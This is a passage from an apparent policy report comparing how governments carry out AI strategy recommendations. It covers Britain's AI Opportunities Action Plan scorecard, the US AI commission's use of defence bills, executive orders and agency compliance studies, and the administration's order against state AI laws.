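| Support and grow the AI Security Institute | Yes: £240 million | Partly: 30 models tested, effect on their makers not reported |
| Appoint sector champions to develop adoption plans | Partly: eight champions, no published plans | None reported |
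| Create a unit to build a UK stake in frontier AI | Yes: up to £500 million | Partly: £8 million for a drug-discovery dataset, computing time for start-ups |

By output, five of the eight are complete and three are partly complete. By outcome, none is complete, four are partly complete and four have no results to show. Another reader might score one or two rows differently, but it would be hard to get the outcome column near 76%.

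Outcomes are not always the fairer measure, however. The scholarship was not due until autumn 2026 and the computing target runs to 2030, so a lack of results after one year does not indicate failure. Outcomes also have many causes. The most impressive figure in the progress report is that AI now assists with a third of chest X-rays in the National Health Service, about 2.4 million scans. Officials credit a separate AI Diagnostic Fund, and none of Clifford's 50 recommendations mentions medical scans. In a similar case from the American audit, the Department of Energy had identified 16 possible data-centre sites three months before the plan came out.

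Some figures that look like outcomes are closer to outputs. Ministers reported that companies had delivered more than one million AI courses in half a year, towards a goal of giving 10 million workers AI skills by 2030. One worker can take several courses, and the progress report doesn't show how many workers finished a course or used what they learned at work.

### Should governments mark their own work?

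Official scorecards have a large advantage because officials can see inside departments. The Wilson Center could not assess almost a third of the American recommendations, but a White House team could settle most of those quickly by phone. The auditors themselves recommended that Congress require the administration to publish a regular report tied to the 103 items.

Publishing a status for every recommendation also makes it harder for one to lapse unnoticed. The British government gave all 50 recommendations a date and a mark and admitted that it had missed 12, whereas the managers of France's AI strategy stopped tracking their indicators. In its *Quarterly report January March 2026* (2026) on a related plan for digital government, the British government also acknowledged a delay, rescheduling new leadership structures between central and local government for the summer.

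The problem with these scorecards is that the same people write the promise, decide what counts as keeping it and award the mark. The British progress report contains no general rule for when an action counts as met, and the copyright case suggests that the scorers did not always apply the same standard. Adding up the marks is also misleading, because support for hiring AI specialists counts as much as a twentyfold expansion of national computing power.

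Ministers could easily fix much of this by stating in their published response what evidence would show that each recommendation was complete. An auditor with legal access to the files would do better still, since it could check work that outsiders cannot see.

### Who keeps the score now

A scorecard also needs a permanent owner, and the British one lost its own within six months. When the government responded to Clifford, Kyle set up an AI Opportunities Unit in DSIT to report regularly to the technology secretary on progress. In July 2026 Andy Burnham replaced Keir Starmer as prime minister and abolished both the department and the post of technology secretary.

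Responsibility for AI strategy, AI in the public sector and the AI Security Institute moved to the centre of government, according to the Cabinet Office's *Machinery of Government changes* (2026). A new AI Taskforce there directs and carries out the strategy. The Cabinet Office's *AI to power change at the heart of government* (2026) names Patrick Vallance, a former chief scientific adviser, as the Taskforce's chair, reporting directly to the prime minister. Narayan, now AI minister with a seat at cabinet meetings, leads it. The Taskforce is therefore the obvious body to take over Clifford's plan, but neither announcement mentions the plan by name.

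Ball (2026) reported in *Burnham's First Week Redraws the Map of UK Tech Governance* that the culture department took over the government's AI incubator, which had built several of the tools in the progress report, and the business department took over AI adoption in the wider economy. Ball doubted that the minister nominally in charge would oversee much of this day to day. A consultant who works closely with the government told Ball that no work would get done before September or October, while officials found out whom they now worked for.

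The new government has kept paying for parts of the plan. In October 2026 the chancellor, John Healey, announced another £120 million for the AI Security Institute and £60 million for the Sovereign AI Fund, which grew out of the unit Clifford had proposed (HM Treasury, *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI*, 2026). Both sums extend Clifford's recommendations, but Healey presented them as part of the new government's own approach to AI. By the plan's second anniversary, on 13 January 2027, it should become clear whether the Taskforce is still tracking how many of the 50 recommendations have been met.

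## Must-pass legislation: the US National Security Commission on AI

The US National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI) depended less on the executive than Matt Clifford's plan, which lost the department that ran it when the ministers changed. The commission published proposals as draft statute and gave them to legislators already working on the annual defence bill, the NDAA. Congress enacted the first of them in January 2021 over President Trump's veto, which was unrelated to AI. Most of the changes the commission won this way were small, though, and the new legal duties fell on the Pentagon and other agencies, not on AI companies.

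### Why other measures travel on the defence bill

Most bills in Congress never reach a final vote, but the annual defence bill always has. The act for fiscal year 2021 was the 61st in a row, according to *FY2021 National Defense Authorization Act* (Towell, 2021). The armed services committees of the House and Senate each write a version, other members add amendments, and negotiators merge the two into one text. Each chamber then votes on the whole, so a legislator who objects to one clause can oppose it only by voting against the entire bill, including a pay rise for soldiers.

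Members of Congress have long used the defence bill to advance their own proposals. According to *The NDAA* (Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold, 2026), the Nunn-Lugar programme, which paid to secure and dismantle Soviet weapons, began as a proposed amendment to the bill. The paper also cites the 2019 act's effective ban on government use of equipment from the Chinese firms Huawei and ZTE.

The route has two limits. The armed services committees cover only their own subjects, so a measure on immigration or taxation needs the consent of other committees. The act also authorises spending, but the money comes from separate appropriations bills, and appropriators can decline to fund an authorised programme.

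### Draft text, delivered on time

In March 2018 Elise Stefanik, a Republican from New York, introduced a bill to establish the commission, and Congress created it through that year's defence act. By 2020 Stefanik was the senior Republican on the House subcommittee that handled military AI, and James Langevin, a Democrat, chaired it. The commissioners were advising two people well placed to put their advice into the annual defence bill.

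NSCAI's final report was not due until March 2021, but the commission published its *First Quarter Recommendations* (2020) in March 2020, shortly after the president's budget request and while Congress was starting on the 2021 bills. In the covering letter, the commissioners gave the budget and authorisation calendar as a reason for publishing every quarter.

The commission also kept the cost of its proposals down. Its defence budget proposals mostly moved money within existing totals, and only its civilian research proposals needed new money.

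The memo's second appendix is bill text, with a blank for the section number. One clause would require the Secretary of Defense to add, within a year, a subtest on computational thinking to the aptitude test that the armed forces give recruits. Computational thinking here means skills such as breaking a problem into parts, spotting patterns and devising algorithms. The Secretary would then have to use the scores to place recruits, as with any other subtest. The clause is a single paragraph that a committee aide could have copied straight into the bill.

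The House committee reported its bill on 9 July 2020, less than four months after the memo. At a hearing that September, recorded in the House Armed Services Committee's *Interim Review of the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence Effort* (2021), Langevin said the House bill carried 11 provisions based on the memo, most of them about the workforce. The bill's table of contents, reproduced in Bill Sponsor's *William M. (Mac) Thornberry National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2021* (2020), supports this. Eleven section titles match proposals in the memo, and seven of those concern hiring, training or exchanging staff. The House bill copied some of the commission's headings word for word, including "Measuring and incentivizing programming proficiency", which also appears in the final law.

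A cybersecurity commission that included Langevin did even better with the same bill. In December 2020, Congress was about to adopt 25 of the commission's 52 legislative proposals, according to the Washington think tank FDD (2020).

### What became law

Congress often kept more of the commission's wording than of its demands. The table follows four proposals from the memo through the House bill to the enacted law. It uses the section-by-section account in Stanford HAI's *Summary of AI Provisions from the National Defense Authorization Act 2021* (2021) and, for the programming tests, ETO AGORA's *FY2021 NDAA, Division A, Title II, Section 241*, an entry in a database of AI laws.

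| The commission's request, March 2020 | House bill, July 2020 | Enacted law, January 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Test staff on coding and AI, and pay bonuses for skill | Section 222 | Section 241, with special pay of at most 20% of basic pay |
| A steering committee on emerging technology, chaired jointly by two defence leaders and a senior intelligence official | Section 241 | Section 236, which permits the committee but does not require it, and ends it in October 2024 |
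| The head of the Pentagon's Joint AI Center to report to the Secretary of Defense | Section 217 | Section 232, under which the head reports to the Deputy Secretary |
| Self-assessments of whether agencies can buy AI responsibly | Section 248 | Section 235, a Pentagon assessment within 180 days and a briefing to Congress |

Congress weakened the steering committee proposal the most. The commission wanted a body with enough authority to make the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies act together. Congress allowed the Secretary to set one up but did not require it, and the Secretary had little need for that permission.

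Tara Rigler, a former spokesperson for the commission, counted 19 recommendations in the fiscal 2021 act, according to *U.S. AI Strategy In Gear* (2021) in The Batch, an AI newsletter. The number is plausible but hard to reproduce. Six sections match the memo: the four in the table, section 1751, on hiring AI specialists directly, and section 5106, on a shared research computing resource. Rigler also named the recruits' test and AI training for human resources staff, which brings the total to eight. The rest depends on how one counts, because Rigler counted recommendations and a single section can carry out several. Some of the act's AI provisions also had other authors. Stanford HAI, a university institute, claims a leading role in shaping the research computing section.

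*The Batch* also gives a much larger figure, "over 190 laws" in 2021 alone, which it credits to a Wired article on the commission's legacy. That figure cannot be right, because Congress passed fewer than 190 laws on all subjects that year. Public laws are numbered in order, and the defence act signed on 27 December 2021 was only the 81st law of a Congress that had begun that January. The figure may be a garbled count of clauses in bills then pending, or of recommendations, since the commission's final report made hundreds, according to Marine Corps Times (2021). For enacted law, 19 recommendations in the fiscal 2021 act is the better-supported figure.

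The commission closed in October 2021. Two months later, Congress required the Secretary of Defense to respond to its recommendations about the department, in section 247 of the fiscal 2022 defence authorization act (full text in ETO AGORA's *FY2022 NDAA, Section 247*). Each year for two years, the Secretary had to tell the defence committees whether the department would carry out each recommendation. If so, the Secretary had to give a timeline and the resources needed; if not, a justification. The Secretary also had to brief the committees on progress and funding.

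This was in effect a government response, and it was stricter than Britain's in one respect because the law required a reason for every refusal. But the Secretary had to give it only to the committees, not to the public. The reports do not seem to be publicly available, so outsiders cannot tell which recommendations the Pentagon refused. Section 247 also covered only the Pentagon, while many of the commission's largest proposals were for the White House, the civilian science agencies or Congress.

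### What Congress left out

In March 2021 the commission's leaders told two House subcommittees that this was no time for "incremental toggles to federal research budgets". Their *Joint Written Testimony* (Schmidt, Work and colleagues, 2021) set out what they wanted instead.

The government had requested $973 million for civilian AI research in fiscal 2020. The commission first asked Congress to double that to $2 billion for 2021, and then to double it each year until it reached $32 billion in 2026. Civilian AI research budgets grew but stayed in the low billions.

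Legislators were willing to spend on computer chips, which the commission also wanted. They authorised subsidies for chip factories in the fiscal 2021 defence act and provided about $52 billion in a separate law in 2022. Chip makers and the Pentagon had also pressed for the subsidies, so the commission deserves only part of the credit. Still, the episode shows that a defence authorisation can lead to funding if supporters then secure an appropriation.

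The commission wanted the vice president to chair a Technology Competitiveness Council in the White House. NSCAI's *Interim Report and Third Quarter Recommendations* (2020) had already called for a council of this kind three months before the fiscal 2021 act became law. In that act, Congress instead created a National AI Initiative Office inside the White House science office. The initiative office coordinates research and has no authority over trade or defence. Neither President Biden nor President Trump set up the council, although a president could do so without Congress.

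The commission proposed a digital service academy, an accredited university to train technologists for the civil service. Commissioners said Congress was interested (Defense One, 2021), but legislators never founded it. A new university needs a campus, a faculty and decades of funding, so creating one takes more than adding text to a bill.

The commission asked for more visas and green cards for AI specialists. In 2022 the House voted to exempt people with doctorates in science and engineering from the green card limits, but negotiators dropped the exemption from the final chips law. The judiciary committees handle immigration law, and the commission had no ally there like Langevin or Stefanik.

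**Safeguards on government use.** The commission proposed that Congress require agencies including the FBI, the Department of Homeland Security and the intelligence agencies to assess the risks and impacts of AI, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2021). The privacy group EPIC writes in *AI Commission Report Recommends Key Safeguards* (2021) that the final report also called for an independent auditor of AI systems, a larger role for the federal privacy oversight board, and a task force to recommend legal restrictions.

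EPIC objected that these were procedures rather than limits. It had urged the commission to propose binding restrictions, and the commission passed that question to another task force. VentureBeat reported that the American Civil Liberties Union made a similar complaint, arguing that civil rights protections should come first.

Congress enacted a weaker version of this recommendation. The fiscal 2023 defence act ordered agencies to list their uses of AI and told the White House budget office to consider the commission's recommended practices when writing guidance, but it did not require impact assessments from the FBI and the intelligence agencies. Legislators chose these milder requirements even though they had the text for the stronger one and a bill to put it in. Unlike with the other items on the list, cost and committee boundaries explain little here, because an impact assessment is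 cheap and the defence act did reach civilian agencies.

### One recommendation followed to the end

The best test of the route through must-pass legislation is the National AI Research Resource (NAIRR), a proposed pool of computing power and data for academics who can't afford the resources companies have. In March 2020 the commission asked for a pilot and a task force to study the idea.

Congress acted on the study within ten months. It had first considered a National AI Initiative as a separate bill, in which section 106 called only for the government's audit office to report on computing needs. The corresponding section of the defence act creates a NAIRR task force and requires it to produce a roadmap and an implementation plan.

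The task force published its plan in January 2023 and put the cost at $2.6 billion over six years. Congress did not provide the money. Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI set up the pilot instead, and the National Science Foundation (NSF) launched it in January 2024. The pilot continued after Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

The NAIRR pilot can end whenever the NSF runs short of money, so supporters have tried to put NAIRR into law through the CREATE AI Act, first introduced in 2023. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Don Beyer, a Virginia Democrat, reintroduced it in the House in March 2025. *Young, Colleagues Introduce Bill to Advance AI Innovation, Reliability for Americans* (Office of Senator Todd Young, 2026) announced a Senate version in April 2026, with two sponsors from each party. On 25 June 2026 the House science committee approved Obernolte's bill 29–0,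 according to LegiScan's *CREATE AI Act of 2025* (2025).

Six years after the commission's memo, the proposal had got no further than the committee, though nobody on the committee opposed it. The Computing Research Association (CRA), which represents university computer science departments, had predicted the difficulty in *CREATE AI Act, Which Establishes NAIRR, Reintroduced* (2025), judging that the bill would have to join a larger package to advance. It also warned that passing the bill might not help much, because without an appropriation the NSF would have to cut other research to run NAIRR, and private donations were unlikely to fill the gap.

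Congress has ordered a plan and a president has ordered a pilot, but by the summer of 2026 nobody had authorised or funded the full programme. Sponsors keep reviving the recommendation, though the defence bill included only its cheapest part.

### Whether the commissioners' companies gained

The 15 commissioners included Safra Catz, who ran Oracle; Andrew Jassy, then head of Amazon's cloud business; Andrew Moore of Google; and Eric Horvitz of Microsoft. The chair, Eric Schmidt, had run Google. All four companies sold computing to the government, and their executives helped write advice that the military should adopt AI faster, the state should create markets for it, and researchers should get publicly funded cloud computing. *The Batch* reported that some critics warned that closer ties between the military and private companies could give companies an interest in conflict.

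In its defence, the commission pointed out that Congress and the executive branch had picked its members, that these included academics and former officials as well as executives, and that they all agreed on the final report after consulting civil society groups. The preface also presented openness as one of the commission's two guiding principles. This part of the defence is weaker, because EPIC had to sue the commission to make it hold open meetings and release its records.

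The list of enacted proposals is a better defence. Coding tests, training for human resources staff and workspaces for people awaiting security clearance would do little for a cloud company. Congress never funded the proposal with the most obvious commercial value, a full-scale national computing resource, and companies have so far donated resources to the pilot. Still, a commission can help an industry even if Congress enacts none of its proposals. This commission told Congress in its final report that the country would lose to China unless it bought and built more AI. A company selling AI to the Pentagon benefits if legislators believe that, though nobody can measure the effect from a list of statutes.

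### A task force with no bill waiting

In February 2024 the leaders of both parties in the House set up a 24-member task force on AI. Obernolte led it with Ted Lieu, a California Democrat. In principle it had an advantage over the commission, because its members were legislators and could sponsor bills themselves.

The task force's timing was far worse. It published its 89 recommendations on 17 December 2024, six days after the House passed the final text of that year's defence bill and one day before the Senate did. That Congress ended on 3 January, and its unfinished bills lapsed. The recommendations were also general directions to Congress, not draft clauses, so even if the report had come out in the spring, someone else would have had to write the legislation.

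Obernolte has since done some of that. Besides the CREATE AI Act, his office released *The Great American AI Act*, a discussion draft dated 2 June 2026. Members circulate such drafts for comment before introducing a bill. This one opens with a title on governing frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models, and has a separate section on NAIRR. The draft came a year and a half after the report, whereas recommendations from the commission's March memo reached a committee-approved bill in less than four months.

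Different ambitions explain part of the gap. No company had a reason to fight a coding test for soldiers, but a law on frontier AI would put duties on companies, which would then hire lobbyists. It would also raise the question of whether states may keep their own rules.

### The route in the fiscal 2026 and 2027 bills

Legislators still use the defence bill to pass AI measures, and they no longer need a commission to propose them. Basumallik and colleagues, who work on AI law and policy, count nearly two dozen AI provisions in the fiscal 2026 act. One bans the government from using certain foreign AI products, including those of the Chinese developer DeepSeek. Another directs the Pentagon to write security standards for AI systems and apply them to its contractors. That is about as close as the act comes to binding AI companies, and it applies only to those that want defence contracts.

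Another provision, Section 1535, creates an AI Futures Steering Committee that closely resembles the one the NSCAI asked for in 2020. The committee is meant to prepare the Pentagon for advanced AI, including artificial general intelligence, usually taken to mean systems that match people at most intellectual tasks. The Deputy Secretary and the Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, two of the three chairs the commission proposed, lead it.

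This time Congress required the committee rather than merely permitting it. The Pentagon had to set it up by 1 April 2026, and it must report to Congress by 31 January 2027 and close at the end of 2027. But Congress gave it no staff or budget and required only quarterly meetings, so it may meet three or four times before the report is due. By 30 June 2026 no public document showed that the committee existed. The Pentagon had no duty to announce it, so outsiders can't tell whether it exists, as with section 247. Basumallik and colleagues think the interest of a single senator could make the difference, and Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican, wrote to the Secretary in March to ask for a briefing.

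The act's deadlines are also slow for a subject like AI. Section 1533 gives the Pentagon until June 2027 to write a standard method for assessing AI models and until January 2028 to apply it to its major systems. The definition of a major system covers those with at least 500 users a year in the department, so a powerful model that a small team uses for a sensitive purpose could fall outside it.

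The must-pass defence bill protects a clause only if negotiators believe the bill will still pass with the clause in it. Late in 2025, House leaders tried to add a measure blocking state AI laws to the fiscal 2026 bill, but dropped it after objections from both parties.

By mid-October 2026, the full House and the Senate Armed Services Committee had each passed a version of the fiscal 2027 defense authorization bill, according to *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* (Cooper and Burke, 2026). The drafts include provisions on autonomous weapons, AI procurement and rival states' AI capabilities. A proposal that was in neither version by then can be added only through a Senate amendment or in the final negotiations, where a few senior members decide without hearings.

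## Executive orders: binding on US agencies until revoked

A president can act on a recommendation by signing an executive order at any time, without waiting for the annual defence bill, but the next president can revoke it just as quickly. President Biden's order of October 2023 gave agencies about 150 tasks, and they soon completed many of them. President Trump revoked the order 448 days after Biden signed it.

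### What an order can reach

A president's power to give orders comes from the Constitution or from statutes. An order can therefore direct people who work in the executive branch, but it can't make new law for everyone else or spend money that Congress has not voted. Orders usually state these limits in their final section. *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2025), Trump's order against state AI laws, is typical. It requires agencies to act "consistent with applicable law and subject to the availability of appropriations", and it gives nobody outside government a right to enforce it in court. If an agency ignores the order, the president can dismiss the official responsible and Congress can hold a hearing, but a citizen can do very little.

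Orders can apply to companies if a statute already gives an agency power over them. Biden's order required developers of the largest AI models to report to the government under the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the government demand information from industry for national defence. A president can also tell agencies what to buy, which affects only companies that sell to the government.

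An order ends when a president revokes it, Congress overrides it or a court blocks it. Revocation affects standing duties, such as filing a quarterly report, much more than one-off tasks that agencies have already finished, such as publishing a study.

### How well agencies obeyed

Three studies by researchers at Stanford University show how far agencies comply with executive orders. In *The Bureaucratic Challenge to AI Governance*, Lawrence, Cui and Ho (2023) examined two orders from Trump's first term, one on American leadership in AI (2019) and one on trustworthy AI in government (2020), together with the AI in Government Act of 2020. They split the three texts into 45 requirements, such as publishing a report or considering AI in a budget request. In October and November 2022 they searched the public record for evidence that agencies had met each requirement, giving them the benefit of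 the doubt where the wording of a requirement was vague.

The researchers could verify fewer than 40% of the requirements as implemented. Their detailed count is lower, at about a quarter: 11 implemented, seven missed and 26 impossible to determine. Those figures add up to 44, one short of the total, and the summary table seems to have its "implemented" and "not implemented" headings swapped.

Deadlines helped get work done under the orders but not under the Act. Agencies missed all four of the Act's dated requirements, including one to create a job category for AI specialists in the civil service. They completed more of the dated tasks in the two orders, though often late. The White House budget office, for example, told agencies how to approach regulating AI about 16 months after its deadline.

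The budget office's memo asked agencies with regulatory powers to publish a plan, but it did not say which agencies it covered. The researchers asked a member of the responsible committee and got no answer, so they decided themselves that it covered 41. Eighteen months after the deadline, five of the 41 (12%) had published a plan. The Department of Health and Human Services listed 11 statutes that allowed it to regulate AI. The Department of Energy wrote "None" in every section of its plan.

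The 2020 order also required agencies to publish a list of their AI uses. Of 220 agencies that the order might have covered, 168 had no list. Some of those may not have used AI, so the researchers also looked at 49 agencies with known uses, and 23 of those had published no list. The Department of Homeland Security published a list but left out the facial recognition system that border officers use to check travellers. Customs and Border Protection had already described that system at length on its own website, so the omission was more likely due to confusion than concealment.

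Lawrence and colleagues mostly blamed a lack of expert staff and committed leaders, made worse by vague instructions. They also raised the possibility that officials work less hard on an order they expect to be short-lived. Trump signed the 2020 order after losing the election.

### What improved under the 2023 order

Biden's order named a responsible official for most tasks and often set a deadline. Researchers built a public tracker of its 150 requirements, and Stanford HAI's *Transparency of AI EO Implementation* (2024) reported their first check. The White House had announced that agencies had completed all 21 requirements due within 90 days. The researchers confirmed progress on 19 of them, or 90%.

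Only 11 of the 19 were fully implemented and the other eight were in progress, so the 90% figure falls to 52% if partial progress is excluded. Counting partial progress made a much larger difference to the scores for the 2025 AI Action Plan. By day 180, Stanford HAI's *Tracking U.S. Executive Action on AI* could confirm 49 of the 69 requirements (71%) that the White House counted as complete.

Many early tasks were also small. In the first 90 days, agencies set up two task forces and published seven requests for information or comments. But the National Science Foundation launched the NAIRR computing pilot, and the government's personnel office let agencies hire AI specialists without the usual competitive process.

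Some of the information the researchers could not see was secret for good reason. The Department of Homeland Security did not publish details of agencies' assessments of AI risks to critical infrastructure, which might have helped an attacker. The Commerce Department did not reveal what AI developers had told it. Other gaps are harder to excuse. The Department of Transportation was supposed to have set up a working group on AI, but the only evidence for it was the White House's own fact sheet.

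The third study, Stanford HAI's *Assessing the Implementation of Federal AI Leadership and Compliance Mandates* (2025), looked at whether agencies had appointed a chief AI officer and published a plan for complying with the budget office's 2024 memo, as the order and the memo required. It examined 266 agencies, using public information up to 20 October 2024, and reported that 86% had published either a plan or a statement that they did not use AI.

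That percentage covers only 35 of the 266 agencies: the 24 biggest departments and agencies, which a 1990 financial management law lists, and 11 large independent ones. Thirty of the 35 complied, 22 of them on time. Of all 266 agencies, 55 (21%) had published something.

The improvement from 12% to 86% therefore partly reflects a change in which agencies were counted. The 41 agencies in the earlier study included 19 independent regulators, some of them small. The earlier plans also concerned each agency's power to regulate private uses of AI, while the later ones covered the agency's own use. Still, the big departments did improve. Commerce, Transportation and Homeland Security had published no plan under the 2019 order, but all three published one in 2024 within weeks of the deadline.

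The Stanford researchers attributed the improvement to clearer instructions, stronger leadership and outside pressure, including congressional hearings that followed their 2022 findings. The last explanation is plausible, though they have an interest in it because it credits their own work. At least eight agencies, including the Treasury and the Department of Education, published a list of AI uses or an explanation after the 2022 findings.

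Agencies did better at complying formally than at funding and staffing the work. Among publicly named chief AI officers, 89% already had another job, such as chief information officer. About two-thirds of agencies did not ask Congress for specific AI money in their 2025 budget requests. Those that did requested an average of $270,000 for the officer's work, excluding the Pentagon, which requested $435 million. Of 42 agencies with full plans, 25 said they had written guidance on generative AI, but only nine described how their safeguards worked.

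### What was left after 20 January 2025

Stanford published the third study on 17 January 2025. Three days later Trump took office and revoked Biden's order and dozens of Biden's other actions in a single order. On 23 January Trump ordered officials to find anything done under Biden's order that conflicted with the new policy, and to suspend, revise or cancel it.

The main parts of the 2023 order fared differently.

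| Part | Outcome | What remained |
|---|---|---|
| Reports to the government by developers of the largest models | Ended | No duty on developers |
| AI Safety Institute, which Commerce created to do work under the order | Renamed, June 2025 | Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) |
| Memo on how agencies use AI | Rewritten, April 2025 | New memo with a single "high-impact" category of uses |
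| Memo on how agencies buy AI | Rewritten, April 2025 | New memo, with more emphasis on competition and American products |
| Chief AI officers | Survived | The new memo on use requires them |
| NAIRR computing pilot | Survived | The National Science Foundation runs it |

The reporting requirement was the part of the order that bound companies. Anyone training a model with more than 10^26 computing operations, a threshold above almost every model at the time, had to tell the Commerce Department about the training, the model's security and the results of safety tests. In September 2024 the department proposed a rule to make the reports quarterly, but did not finish it before Biden left office. The Defense Production Act is still in force, so a later president could order the reports again without asking Congress.

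Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick kept the AI Safety Institute within the national standards agency but renamed it and shifted its emphasis towards national security and American competitiveness. The institute had no power to compel companies before or after the change. It tested models under voluntary agreements that did not depend on the order, which probably made the institute easier to keep.

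The January order gave the budget office 60 days to revise the two Biden memoranda, and the office published replacements on 3 April, ten days late. They still require agencies to appoint a chief AI officer, publish a compliance plan and apply minimum safeguards, such as testing and human oversight, to their riskiest uses of AI, but they drop most of the specific duties to look for discrimination. These rules bind agencies and affect a company only when it sells to one.

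Congress had put the duty to publish lists of AI uses into the fiscal 2023 defence act, so a new president could not revoke it. In the roughly 15 months it had to act, Congress did not do the same for the reporting duty.

The table fits the view that an incoming president keeps whatever helps the government use AI and drops whatever constrains companies. But it has six rows and covers one change of president, so it is weak evidence for a general rule.

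### The orders around the AI Action Plan

The order of 23 January 2025 also commissioned the AI Action Plan. The White House published the plan on 23 July 2025, and that day Trump signed three orders that turned parts of it into instructions.

One order told agencies to speed up permits for large data centres and revoked a Biden order from January 2025 on building AI infrastructure on federal land. Developers can benefit from it, but it doesn't require them to do anything. Another order set up a programme to promote exports of American AI, and companies can choose whether to apply.

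The last of the three orders does affect companies, through their federal contracts. It requires agencies to buy only language models that follow two "unbiased AI" principles, truth-seeking and ideological neutrality. The budget office issued guidance that December, about three weeks after the order's deadline. Only companies that want federal customers have to accept the resulting contract terms.

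The plan had also advised agencies to consider a state's AI rules when awarding discretionary funding. On 11 December 2025, after House leaders had failed to block state AI laws through the defence bill, Trump signed Executive Order 14365, which tried to achieve some of what Congress had declined to enact by instructing agencies.

### An order aimed at the states

A president cannot repeal a state law. Federal law can override (pre-empt) state law, but only through a statute, a valid regulation made under one, or the Constitution itself. *Trump Executive Order Targets State AI Laws* (2025), a note by the law firm ZwillGen, explains that state AI laws stay enforceable unless a court or Congress acts. The December order therefore told federal agencies to put pressure on states by other means, mainly lawsuits and grant conditions.

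| Task | Due | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Justice Department: a task force to sue states | 10 January 2026 | Set up on 9 January |
| Commerce: a list of "onerous" state AI laws | 11 March 2026 | Not public by 24 April |
| Commerce: rules barring states on that list from some leftover broadband money | 11 March 2026 | Not public by 24 April; notice on part of the leftover money on 3 September |
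| Federal Trade Commission (FTC): a statement on when its law overrides state laws | 11 March 2026 | A proposal on 1 July |
| Federal Communications Commission: start work on a national reporting standard | 90 days after the Commerce list | Waiting for the list on 24 April |
| White House advisers: a proposal for Congress | No date | Four pages in March |

The attorney general set up the task force on time, as Broadband Breakfast's *DOJ Launches Task Force to Challenge State AI Regulations* (2026) reported, but this took only one memo. The three harder tasks due in March were all late, according to Axios' *Trump's missed AI deadlines* (2026), which noted that agencies had little time to write new policies that could survive in court. The order also made the broadband penalty and the communications commission's work depend on the Commerce Department's list, so neither can properly start without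 it.

The largest threat was to broadband money. States had funds left over from a federal programme for rural internet connections, and the order would make states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for the part not needed to build networks, as far as federal law allows. About $20 billion was on hold in June 2026, according to Roll Call's *Billions in rural broadband funds still on hold* (2026). In September the agency in charge said that some of the remainder would pay for connecting homes and businesses that still lacked service, but that further guidance on other uses was not coming right away (Neenan, 2026, *More Non-Deployment Guidance Not Coming Soon, NTIA Says*). The threat may still influence legislatures, though no state has yet received the money and, as far as public reports show, none has lost funds over an AI law.

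The FTC's work comes closest to binding companies directly. Its proposed statement interprets a statute that already prohibits unfair and deceptive practices. According to Arnold & Porter (2026), the commission would pursue companies that secretly steer their systems' answers towards aims users have not asked for. The proposal also sets out the pre-emption argument Trump had asked for, that a state law is void where it conflicts with the federal scheme. The commission took public comments until 31 July. Even a final statement would only be the commission's reading of the statute, and a court could disagree.

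The proposal uses Colorado's AI Act as its example, as the order did. The commission wrote in a press release that the act appeared to coerce companies into altering their models' output (FTC, 2026). Colorado's legislature had already changed the act by then. Arnold & Porter call it "since-revised", while Sequeira (2026), in *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology*, describes the original rules as already repealed. Legislators had postponed the act in August 2025, months before Trump signed the order, so the order may not explain the change.

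### What courts and Congress have done since

The administration has gone to court mainly by joining cases that companies had started. On 9 April 2026 xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, sued over the Colorado act, which required developers and users of AI systems involved in decisions such as mortgages and hiring to guard against discrimination. The Justice Department (2026) moved to join the case on 24 April. It argued that the act violated the constitutional guarantee of equal protection because it made companies prevent unintended disparities between groups but exempted discrimination meant to increase diversity. Because this argument rests on the Constitution, the department could have made it without Trump's December order.

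Minnesota's law has been harder to block. It bans AI tools that create realistic nude images from photographs of clothed people, with penalties of $500,000 per violation. xAI sued on free speech grounds in late July 2026, days before the law took effect, and the Justice Department filed in its support (Constantin, 2026, *DOJ backs xAI in fight over Minnesota nudify ban*). On 4 September the judge refused to block the law, largely because xAI had waited three months to sue and had not shown irreparable harm. xAI appealed the same day (AI Challenge Watch, *X.AI LLC v. Ellison*). The judge also thought the balance of interests weighed heavily in the state's favour (Law360, *Musk's XAI Can't Block Minn. Ban On Image 'Nudification'*). The ruling leaves open whether the ban is constitutional, and the appeal may not settle that either.

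The White House had said it would not target state laws that protect children and consumers. But the order's child safety exemption covers only the proposal to Congress and does not limit which state laws the Justice Department may challenge.

The order has not deterred states much. Legislators, some of them Republican, introduced more AI bills in 2026 than in 2025, according to the Associated Press report *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (ABC News, June 2026). Illinois legislators passed a bill, almost unanimously, that would make developers of large models hire an independent auditor to check whether they follow their own safety policies. The same report found no sign that the White House had enforced the order by suing a state or withholding money, which is correct if joining xAI's case doesn't count as suing. The order may have had more effect in private, since Axios reported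 that White House officials had called legislators in Republican states to seek changes to bills they disliked.

Congress had passed no law overriding state AI rules by the autumn of 2026, but the order did lead to a proposal for it to debate. In June, Obernolte and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a discussion draft that would override state AI laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). The draft would also write existing federal AI programmes into law, which would protect them from being revoked as Biden's order was (Kelley, 2026, *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years*). Senior members of both parties criticised the draft within days. A Senate draft reported in September would also override state laws, while giving the government power to block unsafe models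 (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*).

The Democrats' gains in the November midterm elections make a purely deregulatory law less likely. Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, expects the patchwork of state laws to continue, though a federal standard is possible. It would need Trump's signature or enough votes to override a veto. Until one becomes law, the December order is the administration's main instrument against state AI laws, and the president who takes office in January 2029 can revoke it on their first day.

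## Public money: France's two reviews and Canada's research strategy

American executive orders provide no funding of their own, but ministers in France and Canada have acted mainly by spending, and research got the largest share of the early money. France is the better documented case because its government commissioned two AI reviews six years apart and public auditors later examined the spending. For their November 2025 report on the national AI strategy, auditors from the Cour des comptes examined about twenty public bodies and interviewed some fifty people. Ministries could contest the draft before publication, so the figures are probably the best available, though the auditors call those for the first phase approximations.

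### From a recommendation to a budget line

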